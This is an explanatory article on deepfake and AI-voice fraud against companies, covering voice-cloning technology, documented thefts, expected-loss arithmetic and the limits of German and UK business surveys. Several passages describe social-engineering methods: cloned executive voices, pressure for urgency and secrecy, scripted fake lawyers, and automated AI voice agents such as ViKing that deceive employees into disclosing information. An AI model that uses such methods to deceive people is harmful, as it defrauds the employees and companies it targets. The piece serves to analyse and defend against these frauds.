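# Deepfake and AI-voice call attacks on companies: how often they happen, what they cost and what stops them

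## How deepfakes and AI voice calls are used against companies

Deepfake and AI-voice attacks on companies are a form of social engineering, which means deceiving employees to gain access to a firm's money or computer systems. The attacker phones, leaves a voice message or joins a video meeting, using software to produce a different voice or face. The attacker usually poses as someone an employee would obey or want to help, such as the chief executive, a lawyer on a confidential deal, a colleague who cannot log in or a promising job applicant. Fraudsters impersonated such people by phone and email long before synthetic speech was convincing, and most still do so without it. But a stranger can now sound like a particular person after obtaining a few seconds of that person's speech. These attacks remain a small fraction of those that companies face, although single thefts have run to tens of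 millions of dollars.

### Terms that overlap

A deepfake is audio, video or an image that AI has generated or altered so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The word comes from a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, according to *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a survey by Ajder, Patrini and colleagues at the security company Deeptrace. In November 2017 that user opened a forum for putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. A voice clone is an audio deepfake that sounds like a particular person speaking.

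In a robocall, a machine places the call and then plays a voice or has software do the talking. The voice doesn't have to be a specific person's. An AI voice agent is software that can converse by phone. It transcribes what the other person says, passes the text to a language model, and reads the model's reply aloud in synthetic speech.

Press accounts tend to run cloning and automation together, but either can occur without the other.

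| | The voice imitates a particular person | The voice imitates nobody |
|---|---|---|
| A human conducts the call | A fraudster speaks or types, and the finance director's cloned voice comes out | A fraudster claims to be from the bank, in a natural voice or a stock synthetic one |
| Software conducts the call | An AI voice agent talks in the finance director's cloned voice | A robocall plays a recorded warning, or an AI voice agent poses as a bank clerk |

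A synthetic voice can pass for human without imitating a particular person. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) generated recordings of scam scripts using two stock voices from a commercial service. Listeners could not reliably tell these recordings from those of real people.

The remaining terms name crimes that can be committed without AI. Vishing, short for voice phishing, means deceiving someone by telephone or voice message into paying, disclosing information or granting access. In executive impersonation fraud, also called CEO fraud, the attacker poses as a senior manager, or as an adviser acting for one, often a lawyer, to get a payment made. Variants listed on the legal site JD Supra include posing as an attorney on confidential or urgent business, often at the end of a working day or week, and posing as a supplier the company already pays.

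Official statistics count many of these frauds as business email compromise. *Business Email Compromise (BEC)*, a guidance page from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), applies the term to scams against people who transfer funds, "frequently" but not always through a hijacked business email account. Bateman (2020), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, pointed out that a convincing cloned call could make the email hacking unnecessary. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists voice cloning among the ways criminals request wire transfers in this category. A theft that involved no email account can therefore still be counted as email fraud.

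### From a short recording to a usable voice

In 2020, the quality of a voice clone still depended heavily on the amount of recorded speech. Bateman reported that a leading vendor claimed it could make a convincing clone from five minutes of speech and a passable one from one minute, but three seconds gave only a "very crude" result. In March 2026, *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, a paper on how to stop models from copying particular people's voices, described high-fidelity cloning from audio samples as short as three seconds.

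The improvement came from first training a model on speech from many people. In SV2TTS, an influential design that *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) places early in this line of work, the model receives each voice as a string of numbers summarising what makes it distinctive. Those numbers come from speaker verification, the technology that checks whether two recordings belong to the same person. After training, the system can compute them from a few seconds of a new voice, then use that voice to read out whatever text the user types. Engineers call the method zero-shot because it needs no retraining for the new speaker. A company therefore cannot protect its chief executive by keeping recordings of him out of the training data.

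Voice cloning has limits. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026), a study of cloning for people with impaired speech, leaves open whether the method preserves the peculiarities of their voices or smooths them away. But a fraudster only needs a copy good enough to convince one listener who already expects to hear the boss, over a phone line that makes every voice less clear. A researcher at the security company Symantec told the Washington Post in 2019, in a report republished by the NZ Herald, that thieves explained away glitches and delays by saying they were in an elevator, in a car or rushing for a flight.

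An attacker using a voice cloned from text has to type during a live call, as the criminal does in Bateman's outline of an attack. With live voice conversion, the attacker speaks and the software changes the voice while keeping the words and most of the delivery. The attacker can interrupt, hesitate or answer an unexpected question. *Defense Against Synthetic Speech* (2026), a paper on detecting such calls, describes real-time conversion as having "striking realism" and notes that background noise and compression can hide any remaining traces. Engineers are still reducing the delay. *Zero-VC* (2026) presents a system that converts speech as it arrives, without waiting for the sounds that follow, and builds on several earlier real-time systems.

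Face conversion does the same for video. Bateman judged in 2020 that existing software could already swap one face for another during a call, and that the poor picture quality of most video calls would help hide the flaws. The fakes can still have noticeable errors. The FBI describes online job interviews in which the applicant's lips did not quite match the speech, or a cough could be heard but not seen. To be convincing, an impersonator also needs knowledge that the software does not provide, such as which deals are pending and how the boss talks to the targeted employee. Bateman thought malicious insiders were especially dangerous because they may have this knowledge.

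Automation has advanced the most since then. Bateman called joining a cloned voice to an automated telephone system "a complex and novel undertaking". Six years later, Bhatti and colleagues cited two working research systems. ViKing links a language model to speech synthesis and telephone lines, and it got people to reveal sensitive information in controlled experiments. ScamAgent keeps track of a scam conversation over many turns. The components for all four boxes of the table therefore exist in 2026, but that doesn't show how often criminals use each.

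Some voice-cloning providers try to prevent misuse. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), which describes a commercial cloning system for talking videos, reports that the platform requires verified consent from the person whose voice is to be cloned, moderates content, and supports inaudible watermarks that software can detect. These measures apply only to that platform's customers. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026), which describes another cloning model, warns that the model could facilitate fraud and urges anyone building products on it to add similar safeguards, but leaves that decision to them. A watermark also does little to help an accountant who receives a call from a cloned voice unless software checks the call for it.

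### Attacks for money

Attackers who want money choose an employee who can send it, typically in accounting or finance, and clone the voice of someone that employee answers to. They can take the voice sample from online videos, voicemail greetings or covert recordings. They may send a message before the call to make the request more believable, and in elaborate cases they email and telephone the employee for weeks or months. They then call and ask for a transfer, presenting the request as urgent, secret or both. The fraud is discovered some time after the employee sends the money.

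In the best-known early case, the head of a British energy company took a call one Friday afternoon in March 2019 from what sounded like the chief executive of its German parent. The caller addressed him by name and told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour to avoid late-payment fines. The bank details came by email, and he sent €220,000 (about $243,000 at the time). According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the attackers called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. He did not pay, because the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number. According to the Washington Post, he phoned his real boss, and while they were speaking the impostor called and demanded to talk to him. The first payment had gone to Hungary,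 then to Mexico and other places. The police investigation ended without a suspect, and the insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the whole loss.

The fraud is well documented, but AI's part in it is less certain than the headlines suggest. The insurer was confident that software had produced the voice, including its German accent, but nobody had recorded the call and the insurer did not know which program the thieves had used. Its fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, tried a commercial product on his own voice and thought the result sounded real, which shows that the method was available in 2019 but not that these thieves used it. Ajder and colleagues wrote a few months later that no one had provided "concrete evidence" of synthetic audio in this or similar reported cases. *From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (Croft, 2019) repeated that caution in Fortune. A deepfake is a reasonable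 inference, but a good human mimic would also fit the known facts.

In June 2020 an employee of a technology company received a voicemail, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with an urgent business deal. The employee reported it, and the security firm NISOS analyzed the recording. Vice's *Listen to This Deepfake Audio Impersonating a CEO in Brazen Fraud Attempt* reports that the analysts found abrupt peaks and dips unlike normal speech, and none of the background noise a real room would have produced. They concluded that the voice was synthetic and did not sound enough like the chief executive. They believed the voicemail was a first message meant to get the employee to call back. Calling the attackers' number would not have verified the request, which is why call-back verification uses a number already on file.

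### Attacks for access

The other aim is to get into the company's systems. JPMorganChase's August 2026 warning, *AI is making social engineering easier than ever*, cites recent reports of a rise in vishing (voice phishing) attempts in which scammers use cloned voices to persuade employees to disclose sensitive information and grant access to internal systems. It adds that criminals can now coordinate email, phone calls, messaging and social media in one attack.

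Attacks that seek a login follow the same stages as those that seek a transfer, but they target someone who holds a useful login or can reset one. A message about an account problem may come first. On the call, the attacker poses as the IT department to an employee, or as an employee to the IT help desk, and asks for a password, a login code or a reset. In Bateman's example, an official at an online retailer hears the voice of a supervisor or IT administrator asking for his username and password; the theft of customer data comes later, by other means. The attacker's login can look like any other and no money is missing at the end of the day, so the company may not discover the attack until data leaks or systems stop working.

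Attackers can also get into a company's systems by posing as job applicants, though this takes longer than a fake call. If the deception works in the interview, the employer routinely gives them an account and perhaps a laptop. The FBI observes that such interviews do not seem to cause significant direct losses, because the goal generally appears to be access to private networks.

The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so it may count an intrusion that began with a cloned voice as a data breach or as ransomware (software that locks a company's systems until it pays). Neither category shows that the attack involved a phone call.

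### Share of attacks, of companies and of money

There are three ways to measure how serious these attacks are: what share of all attacks on companies use a deepfake or an AI voice, what share of companies have been harmed by one, and what share of the money companies lose is lost to them.

Measures of the scale of deepfake fraud can differ widely for the same year, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 companies receive 200,000 fraudulent messages and calls in a year, and 400 of these, or 0.2%, use a cloned voice or face. Ten of the companies, or 1%, fall for one of these deepfakes, and together they lose $20 million. If all the frauds combined cost $50 million, deepfakes account for 40% of the money lost.

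Real data show a similar gap between the number of complaints and the money lost, even leaving AI aside. In the FBI's 2025 figures, which include individuals as well as businesses, phishing and spoofing made up 19% of complaints but only about 1% of reported losses. Business email compromise made up about 2.5% of complaints and nearly 15% of losses.

Each measure can also mislead in its own way. The share of attacks depends on what counts as one attack, and it falls almost to zero if every junk email is counted. The share of companies harmed is easy to confuse with the share that received an attempt, because many people would take "experienced a deepfake" in a survey question to mean receiving an attempt. One large theft can greatly change the share of money, and the cost of an intrusion is hard to determine when no one wired any money. A figure for one measure can't be used for another.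 For example, a survey in which many companies say they have received a deepfake call does not measure how many of them lost anything, or how much they lost.

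## How rare attacks can cause a large share of losses

The expected loss from one kind of attack is the average amount it would cost over many similar years. It is the product of three numbers:

expected loss = number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

A rare kind of attack can cost more in total than a common one if a larger share of attempts succeed, each success costs more, or both. The disproportion ratio is a method's share of losses divided by its share of attacks, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the FBI's 2025 figures, the ratio is about 6 for business email compromise and about 0.05 for phishing and spoofing, although these ratios are based on complaints rather than attacks.

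### An invented example

Suppose a group of companies faces 1,000 attacks in a year. Of these, 990 are ordinary fraudulent emails, of which 2% succeed and cost $10,000 each. The other ten are deepfake calls, of which 20% succeed and cost $1 million each. The expected losses are:

- emails: 990 × 0.02 × $10,000 = $198,000
- deepfake calls: 10 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $2,000,000

The calls make up 1% of the attacks but cause 91% of the expected losses, a disproportion ratio of 91. Every input here is made up, so it matters which of them produces the result.

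| Assumption about the ten calls | Expected loss from the calls | Calls' share of all losses |
|---|---|---|
| As above: 20% succeed, $1 million each | $2,000,000 | 91% |
| They succeed only as often as emails (2%) | $200,000 | 50% |
| Each success costs only as much as an email fraud ($10,000) | $20,000 | 9% |
| Both | $2,000 | 1% |

The loss per success matters most in the example, because a successful call costs 100 times as much as a successful email, while a call is only ten times as likely to succeed. Even if employees fell for the calls no more often than for the emails, the calls would cause half the losses.

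Counting junk emails as attacks inflates the ratio, because it shrinks the calls' share of attacks. Another 9,000 failed junk emails would raise the ratio to 910 without adding to losses. Ratios from two sources are comparable only if both count attacks the same way.

### Why a short record misleads

On average, two of the ten calls succeed. But if each call independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In such a year the companies would lose nothing to deepfakes and might decide that the threat was hype. There is also a 12% chance that four or more calls succeed, making losses at least double the expected amount. Ten failures in a row would not show that the calls rarely work, because even with a 26% success rate, all ten would fail about one time in twenty.

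The example also unrealistically gives every successful call the same cost. Real losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few very large cases make up much of the total. Suppose nine in ten successful calls cost $100,000 and the tenth costs $9.1 million. The average is still $1 million, but a year with ten calls now has an 82% chance of no large theft. In those years, the calls would cost about $184,000 on average, slightly less than the emails, even though calls cause most of the losses over the long run.

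Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain how to calculate the concentration. They use the Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, in which the probability density of a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−α), with α above 2. The largest fraction P of the losses then makes up a share W of the total:

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer α is to 2, the larger the share of the total that comes from a few cases. For household wealth in the United States, α is about 2.32, and the formula implies that the richest 1% hold about a third of it. Cybercrime losses looked even more concentrated. Among complaints of monetary loss that IC3 had referred to law enforcement, the mean loss was $5,580 and the median $575. In a Pareto distribution with that gap, the top 1% of cases account for 78% of the money. Those complaints predate deepfakes, but the same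 calculation applies to any losses this uneven. It is one reason to distrust average losses from small surveys.

Insurance data show a similar pattern for cyber incidents with several victims each. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extracted more than 150 such incidents from claims made between 2020 and 2024. Incidents ten times larger were only five to seven times rarer. If losses grow in proportion to size, each tenfold step up in size adds between 1.4 and 2 times as much to the total as the step below it, so the largest incidents dominate. However, the study measured size by the number of victims, weighted by year, as a stand-in for money. It also covered failures that spread across many organisations, such as the faulty CrowdStrike software update, whereas the loss from a payment fraud against one company is limited to the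 money the deceived employee can send.

In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reported on nine listed companies that had fallen for fraudulent emails. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, they lost nearly $100 million in total, and two of them lost more than $30 million each, together over 60% of the money. The nine companies are not a random sample, but they do show heavy-tailed losses in the kind of fraud that deepfake callers commit. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, reports a more recent large loss, the theft of nearly €100 million from the Italian private bank Fideuram.

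Risk analysts try to allow for rare, large losses by simulating many possible years instead of relying on one average. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), for example, combines the frequency of incidents with a randomly drawn cost for each one to produce a curve giving the probability that losses exceed any given amount. It draws the costs from a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve that analysts often fit to cyber losses, and acknowledges that this understates the most extreme ones. A company that used such a model for deepfake fraud could therefore underestimate its losses in the worst year, even if the model was accurate for ordinary years.

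### What could raise the success rate or the loss

A deepfake call may succeed more often than a fraudulent email, or cost more when it succeeds, for several reasons. Some of these reasons have better support than others, and most could be tested with records that companies, banks and insurers already hold.

Employees may be reluctant to question a chief executive, so imitating a senior person could raise the success rate. Earlier studies ranked authority among the most persuasive psychological cues, but *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), a study of several types of social engineering, found that authority worked worst of the cues tested in phishing emails, well behind greed and trust. The researchers concluded that their authority email was unconvincing. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether authority makes an attack more likely to succeed.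 A better test would have the same caller make the same request, once as the boss and once as a colleague of equal rank.

The pressure of a live call is another possible explanation. A caller can demand an immediate answer and respond to doubts, whereas an employee can set an email aside and mention it to someone. Yet *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* reports that vishing succeeded only 6.6% of the time, against 48.3% for email phishing. The numbers are small (the percentages are consistent with about 60 responses for each type of attack), so they do not settle the question, but they are a reason not to assume that voice attacks work better than written ones. Researchers could test this by sending the same payment request to comparable employees by email, by voicemail and by live call in a familiar voice, then counting how many start a payment.

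Secrecy stops the employee from consulting the colleague who might recognise the fraud. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that a US indictment unsealed in November 2026 accuses three people of targeting thousands of companies and stealing about $129 million. The group allegedly imitated a chief executive with AI, then passed the employee to a fake lawyer. Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* quotes from the handwritten script for the lawyer's call. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement, the lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody had yet. That answer would make it feel disloyal to mention the request even to a colleague. These are allegations, and they show what the fraudsters thought would work. Testing whether secrecy had this effect would require comparing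 employees who told a colleague about the request with those who didn't, including cases in which nobody paid.

The victim's power to approve payments affects the size of the loss more than whether the attack succeeds. According to Brinsa, the indictment describes the typical target as an accounting employee with the authority to approve a large wire transfer. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six victims' alleged losses, which range from about $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. If approval limits determine the size of these thefts, losses should cluster just below the deceived employee's limit, and companies with lower limits should lose less per fraud. An insurer could check this by recording the limit with each claim.

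A fraud can also continue after the first payment. One of the companies in the SEC's report made 14 wire transfers over several weeks at the request of a fake executive, according to Perkins Coie, and stopped only after a foreign bank raised an alert. OCCRP's *Police Dismantle Franco-Israeli Crime Network Behind Theft of €38 Million* describes a gang that obtained about $320,000 from one company and asked for another €500,000 a few days later, when the company's investigators found that the supposed chief executive was calling from Israel. Dated payment records would show how much of each loss followed the first transfer. Linking those later losses to deepfakes would also require evidence that a convincing voice delays discovery for longer than a convincing email does.

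Moving the money abroad quickly makes the loss harder to reverse. The same gang persuaded the finance chief of a Paris property developer to send about €38 million within a few days. Help Net Security's *Authorities break up gang responsible for €38 million CEO fraud* reports that seizures included about €5.1 million from accounts in Portugal, Hungary, Croatia and Spain. Comparing payments of similar size that companies reported after one hour, one day and one week would test whether speed matters; if it does, the recovered share should fall steeply with the delay. But fast transfers raise the disproportion ratio only if deepfake thieves move money faster than email thieves, since both can use the same foreign accounts.

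When the attacker wants access to a company's systems, one stolen login may open many of them, and the damage can far exceed anything the deceived employee could have paid. To measure the loss, an investigator would have to trace the intrusion back to a particular call and add up all the damage that followed.

Most companies lose more than the stolen sum. They may also need investigators, lawyers and staff time, and may lose customers. These costs, often called secondary losses, can reduce deepfakes' share of the total. If every successful fraud in the invented example brought an extra $50,000 in costs, the roughly 20 successful emails would cost about $1.2 million in all, the two successful calls would cost $2.1 million, and the calls' share would drop from 91% to 64%. Secondary losses raise that share only if they grow with the size or publicity of the theft. Companies' full accounts of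 both kinds of fraud, a year or more afterwards, would show whether they do.

### What AI adds over a human impostor

Even a well-measured disproportion ratio would not show that AI caused the losses, because fraudsters choose their victims and have good reason to save their most laborious methods for the richest. Herley (2010) explains in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attacks requiring effort for each victim reach far fewer people than mass emails, so they are profitable only if the attacker selects victims of above-average value. Such victims are rare where value is highly concentrated. In the United States, for example, under 2% of people have above-average wealth. Elaborate calls will therefore tend to coincide with large losses, even if plain emails to the same companies would have taken just as much.

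Examples of large frauds without AI are easy to find. The nine companies that the SEC investigated lost their money to fraudulent emails. In one version, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, someone posing as an executive emailed the finance staff and told them to work with an outside lawyer on a large transfer to a foreign bank. The 2026 indictment alleges almost the same scheme, with a synthetic voice added. The €38 million theft in Paris also relied on people posing as lawyers, and OCCRP's account of it doesn't mention AI.

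The loss due to AI is the difference between what criminals take with it and what the same criminals would have taken without it. Suppose that in the invented example, human impersonators could have made the same ten calls to the same companies with a 10% success rate, taking an expected $1 million. The deepfake calls take $2 million, so only half of that loss is due to AI. These calls account for 91% of all losses, but removing AI would cut the total by about 45%, from $2.2 million to $1.2 million.

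If the calls succeed at rate p with AI and q without it, and nothing else changes, AI accounts for a share 1 − q/p of the losses from those calls. That share is zero if human impostors succeed as often without AI.

There is little direct evidence about q. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) includes a test in which female colleagues phoned 50 bank employees and tried to get their personal online-banking details. Sixteen employees (32%) gave both username and password, and another eight gave only the username. These callers used no voice software, yet they succeeded more often than the deepfake calls in the invented example. However, they were colleagues having a friendly chat, and they asked for personal account details rather than a company payment. Without voice software, a stranger imitating a chief executive whose voice the employee knows well might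 do much worse, and a voice clone should help most in that situation.

AI may also change the number of calls. If few of the gang's members could imitate an American executive, the gang might have managed only five calls without AI. Its expected take would then have been $500,000, and AI would account for three-quarters of the $2 million. AI might also let the gang ask for larger sums. A fair comparison would therefore match deepfake and human calls by type of company, the employee's approval limit and the amount requested, and would include failed attempts, which records of successful thefts leave out.

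### Cheap calls with small losses

AI could also have the opposite effect, making attacks far more common but the loss from each one small. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls targets who take effort but yield nothing the attacker's "false positives", and shows that they make it unprofitable to approach many people who would have paid. Software that holds the conversation reduces the effort wasted on failed calls, so fraudsters could find it worthwhile to phone small firms and junior staff whom they used to ignore.

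If the invented example also included 100,000 automated calls, of which one in a thousand succeeded and took $2,000, those calls would bring in $200,000. They would make up 99% of all attacks and about 8% of losses, a disproportion ratio of less than 0.1. If an analyst combined them with the ten deepfake calls in one category called "AI fraud", that category would have 99% of the attacks and 92% of the losses. Its ratio would be close to 1, which would hide the difference between the many automated calls that take little money overall and the few deepfake calls that take a lot.

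A low success rate may not deter fraudsters when calls are cheap. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested ViKing, the automated caller mentioned earlier, and found that its success rate fell as participants received more explicit instructions to protect information, but did not reach zero. A fraudster paying human callers might give up on well-briefed employees, while one using software could make up for the lower success rate by dialing more numbers.

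Figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis fit this picture, although they concern cryptocurrency scams. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that operations with visible links to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million, against $719,000 for those without. But they also received about nine times as many transfers a day. If the two groups ran for similar periods, the AI-linked operations took roughly half as much per transfer and made more overall because they received more transfers. The figures also don't show that AI tools made these operations grow, since larger operations may just be more likely to buy them.

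In future, attackers may not have to choose between many small frauds and a few large ones. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) write that criminals could either reach millions of people with a generic attack or put great effort into one rich target. They argue that language models could tailor an attack to each victim at scale. They expected the models to be of little benefit to the best-resourced groups, which steal millions from a single victim, because the models of early 2025 were worse than experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. That reason no longer holds in late 2026, and it had little bearing on telephone fraud.

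The 2026 indictment may describe an intermediate stage, since it alleges both thousands of targets and individual losses of several million dollars. If the group approached 5,000 companies, it took an average of about $26,000 per company, even though most presumably paid nothing. Yet one of the accused allegedly still played the lawyer himself, reading from a script. The number of such calls is limited as long as the decisive conversation needs a skilled human. An AI voice agent that could hold that conversation equally well would remove this limit.

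## What surveys of companies report

In spring 2026, 8% of German companies with ten or more employees reported that a deepfake had damaged them in the previous 12 months. In 2025, 85% of IT professionals surveyed by Ironscales, which sells email security, reported attempted deepfake attacks. The two figures are not comparable because only the German one is limited to deepfakes that caused damage.

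Despite such problems, surveys are useful because they can include incidents that never reach the police or an insurer. In the UK, only 40% of businesses that noticed a breach or attack told anyone outside the company about the most disruptive one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

### Damage to German companies

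The longest comparable series on deepfake damage comes from Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry. It has surveyed companies about theft, espionage and sabotage since 2015, and added deepfakes and robocalls to its list of cyberattacks in 2024. Between mid-April and early June, interviewers for Bitkom's *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (2026) telephoned a representative sample of 1,003 companies with at least ten employees and at least €1 million in annual revenue. The respondents, mostly from IT, were managers responsible for protecting their company.

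The interviewers asked which types of cyberattack had caused damage at the company in the past 12 months. These are the percentages of all companies that named each type:

| Type of attack | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 31 | 34 | 25 |
| Attacks on passwords | 24 | 21 | 18 |
| Phishing | 26 | 22 | 16 |
| Flooding servers with traffic (DDoS) | 18 | 25 | 15 |
| Robocalls | 3 | 3 | 14 |
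| Other malware | 21 | 24 | 11 |
| Spoofing (faking a sender or address) | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Deepfakes | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Attacks through website code | 14 | 15 | 8 |

Robocalls and deepfakes were the only types to rise in 2026. Even so, ransomware damaged three times as many companies as deepfakes did.

The percentages do not show how many attacks each company received, and Bitkom does not publish losses in euros for each type of attack, so a disproportion ratio cannot be calculated from the survey.

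Companies could also name more than one type of attack. The 2026 figures add up to 126%, but only 58% of companies reported any damage from cyberattacks, so the average damaged company named about two types. A company that lost money to an automated call in a cloned voice could have named both robocalls and deepfakes, so the share harmed by at least one of the two is between 14% and 22%.

Bitkom gives a margin of error of ±3 percentage points, which applies to answers near 50%. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin is about ±1.7 points for answers near 8% and ±2.1 points for answers near 14%. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain either increase, but a change in what respondents call a deepfake or a robocall could.

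The larger increase is in robocalls, the category whose meaning is less certain. Bitkom's report lists them among "AI-supported" methods but does not define them. Neither does *Wirtschaftsschutz 2026* (Wintergerst, 2026), the slides the association's president used to present the results. The accompanying press release, Bitkom's *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft* (2026), adds only the word "automated". Bitkom's *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft nehmen zu* (2024) comes closest to an explanation, describing deepfakes and robocalls as new methods that AI makes easier.

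A respondent could reasonably have counted a recorded message from a fake bank, a conversation with an AI voice agent, or a flood of nuisance calls that blocked the switchboard. Only the second of these requires AI, so the 14% does not estimate how many companies AI callers have harmed.

Some of these robocalls may have caused damage without fooling anyone, for example by wasting staff time. Robocalls damaged 14% of all companies, or about a quarter of those with any cyber damage, and phishing damaged slightly more. Yet the survey also found that only 18% of companies with cyber damage blamed a lack of security awareness among employees. Another possible explanation is that many managers don't see falling for a convincing call as a lack of awareness.

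"Damage" is also a broad term, since Bitkom's totals include the cost of investigations, legal disputes and lost sales as well as stolen money. A company that hired a consultant after a deepfake call impersonating its chief executive could have reported damage even if it never paid the caller. The 8% therefore can't be taken as the share of companies that deepfake callers stole from.

### The jump in fraud losses

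Bitkom estimates that German companies lost €8.4 billion directly to attempted fraud in 2026, up from €0.9 billion in 2025. Fraud's share of all damage from theft, espionage and sabotage rose from about 0.3% to 4%. (The 4% uses the lower of Bitkom's two totals for 2026, €211 billion.) Deepfakes and robocalls also rose in 2026, but the survey doesn't divide the money by method, so it doesn't show whether they caused the increase. The fraud figure would also include losses to a fake invoice sent by ordinary email.

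Earlier years also give reason for caution. Bitkom's *Wirtschaftsschutz 2025* (2025) puts fraud losses at €3.9 billion in 2023 and €0.8 billion in 2024, a drop of four-fifths that probably doesn't reflect a similar drop in fraud attempts. Other figures in the 2026 table are just as unstable. Damage from patent infringement fell from €16.0 billion to €0.9 billion, a bigger change than the rise in fraud losses.

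Swings like these would occur if a few companies lost far more than the rest, because Bitkom extrapolates from its sample to the whole economy. Suppose, for illustration, that a sample of about a thousand companies represents 300,000. Each respondent then stands for about 300 companies, and one that lost €10 million to fraud would add €3 billion to the national estimate. Two or three large frauds, adding €25 million to the sample's losses, could account for the whole increase of €7.5 billion. The actual weighting may be more complicated, but any survey of this size has the same problem.

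The €8.4 billion is also not an upper limit on what deepfakes cost. If a fake call from the IT department let an attacker into a company's network, the damage would appear under system failures, investigations or extortion. The figure could therefore include very little deepfake fraud, while other categories in the table include damage from deepfakes.

### How sure the companies were

In 2025, 87% of companies were certain that theft, espionage or sabotage had affected them, and another 10% suspected it. In 2026, only 67% were certain and 29% suspected it. The combined share hardly changed, but far more companies were unsure whether they had been affected.

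This uncertainty led Bitkom to publish a range for total damage for the first time. The lower end, €211 billion, counts only companies that were certain an incident had occurred. For the upper end, €270.8 billion, Bitkom added another 19% of companies, the share of suspected cases above the usual 10%. The upper figure matches what these companies would add if their average losses equalled those of the certain ones (211 × 86/67 = 270.8). Nearly €60 billion of the upper estimate therefore depends on incidents that companies suspected but could not confirm.

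Many respondents were also unsure whether attackers were making greater use of AI against their company: 31% were certain, 51% suspected it and 13% said no. In 2025, Bitkom had instead asked for respondents' impression, and 16% answered "definitely" and 50% "rather yes". The new wording may explain part of the increase in the combined share from 66% to 82%.

Bitkom then asked the 82% how they could tell. Just over half pointed to attempts that adapted automatically, and 48% to the high quality of fake audio or video. Only 17% of them, or about 14% of all companies, had evidence from forensic analysis or threat intelligence (information that security specialists gather about attackers).

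The answer about fake recordings also gives a rough idea of how many more companies notice deepfakes than are harmed by them. It amounts to about 39% of all companies, nearly five times the 8% that reported damage. The 39% is based on impressions, and high quality is an unreliable clue, because the better a fake is, the less reason the listener has to suspect it. Still, a survey that asked German companies whether they had "experienced" a deepfake might well have produced a figure nearer 39% than 8%.

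### What the British survey measures

The UK survey has no category for deepfakes or voice cloning. Its closest category is people impersonating the organisation or its staff "in emails or online". Of 2,112 businesses interviewed between August and December 2025, 12% had identified such impersonation in the past year, including failed attempts. The share was 17% two years earlier.

The British fall doesn't necessarily contradict the German increase. The British category covers impersonation of any kind, most of which presumably needs no AI, and its wording doesn't mention telephone calls. The survey's definition of phishing covers fraudulent emails and websites, so an accountant who received a call in the finance director's cloned voice might find no answer that clearly fits. If fraudsters moved from email to the telephone, the British figure could fall even while impersonation as a whole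 increased. Equally, email impersonation may have become less common, and the survey results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The researchers did raise AI in longer interviews with a smaller group. Most organisations were not explicitly aware of AI in attempted attacks but assumed that attackers were using it, particularly to write phishing emails. Respondents to the previous edition found AI-powered impersonation especially worrying, according to a law firm's summary, Slaughter and May's *Government publishes the 2025 Cyber Security Breaches Survey*. Neither finding shows how many businesses had received a deepfake.

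One large travel company described a vishing attack in which criminals who had spent 12 months researching the person they targeted "nearly got away with half a million pounds". The account doesn't mention a synthetic voice, and such research would have helped a human impostor just as much.

In the survey, only 3% of the businesses that had identified any breach or attack had money stolen. Separately, about 3% of all businesses were victims of fraud resulting from a cyber breach or attack. Half of those victims put the cost at £110 or less, while the most expensive tenth of cases cost at least £12,000 each. These figures include all methods, so deepfake fraud that began with a cyber breach can account for only part of them.

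DSIT no longer publishes average costs because, it says, the distribution is so skewed and the sampling error so high that the mean is not a robust statistic. It also acknowledges that rare, very costly incidents are hard to measure in a survey of this size. A £20 million theft could happen in the UK every year without any of the victims being among the 2,000 or so businesses interviewed. The British data are therefore good evidence that most incidents cost little, but they can't reliably show how much the largest ones add to the total.

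### Surveys by companies that sell protection or advice

Security companies and consultancies ask about deepfakes more directly than governments do, but they also stand to gain from alarming answers. Bitkom has an interest too, since it represents technology companies and recommends that businesses spend 20% of their IT budgets on security. A commercial interest can influence which incidents count, which questions the survey includes and which answer becomes the headline, though it doesn't make a result false.

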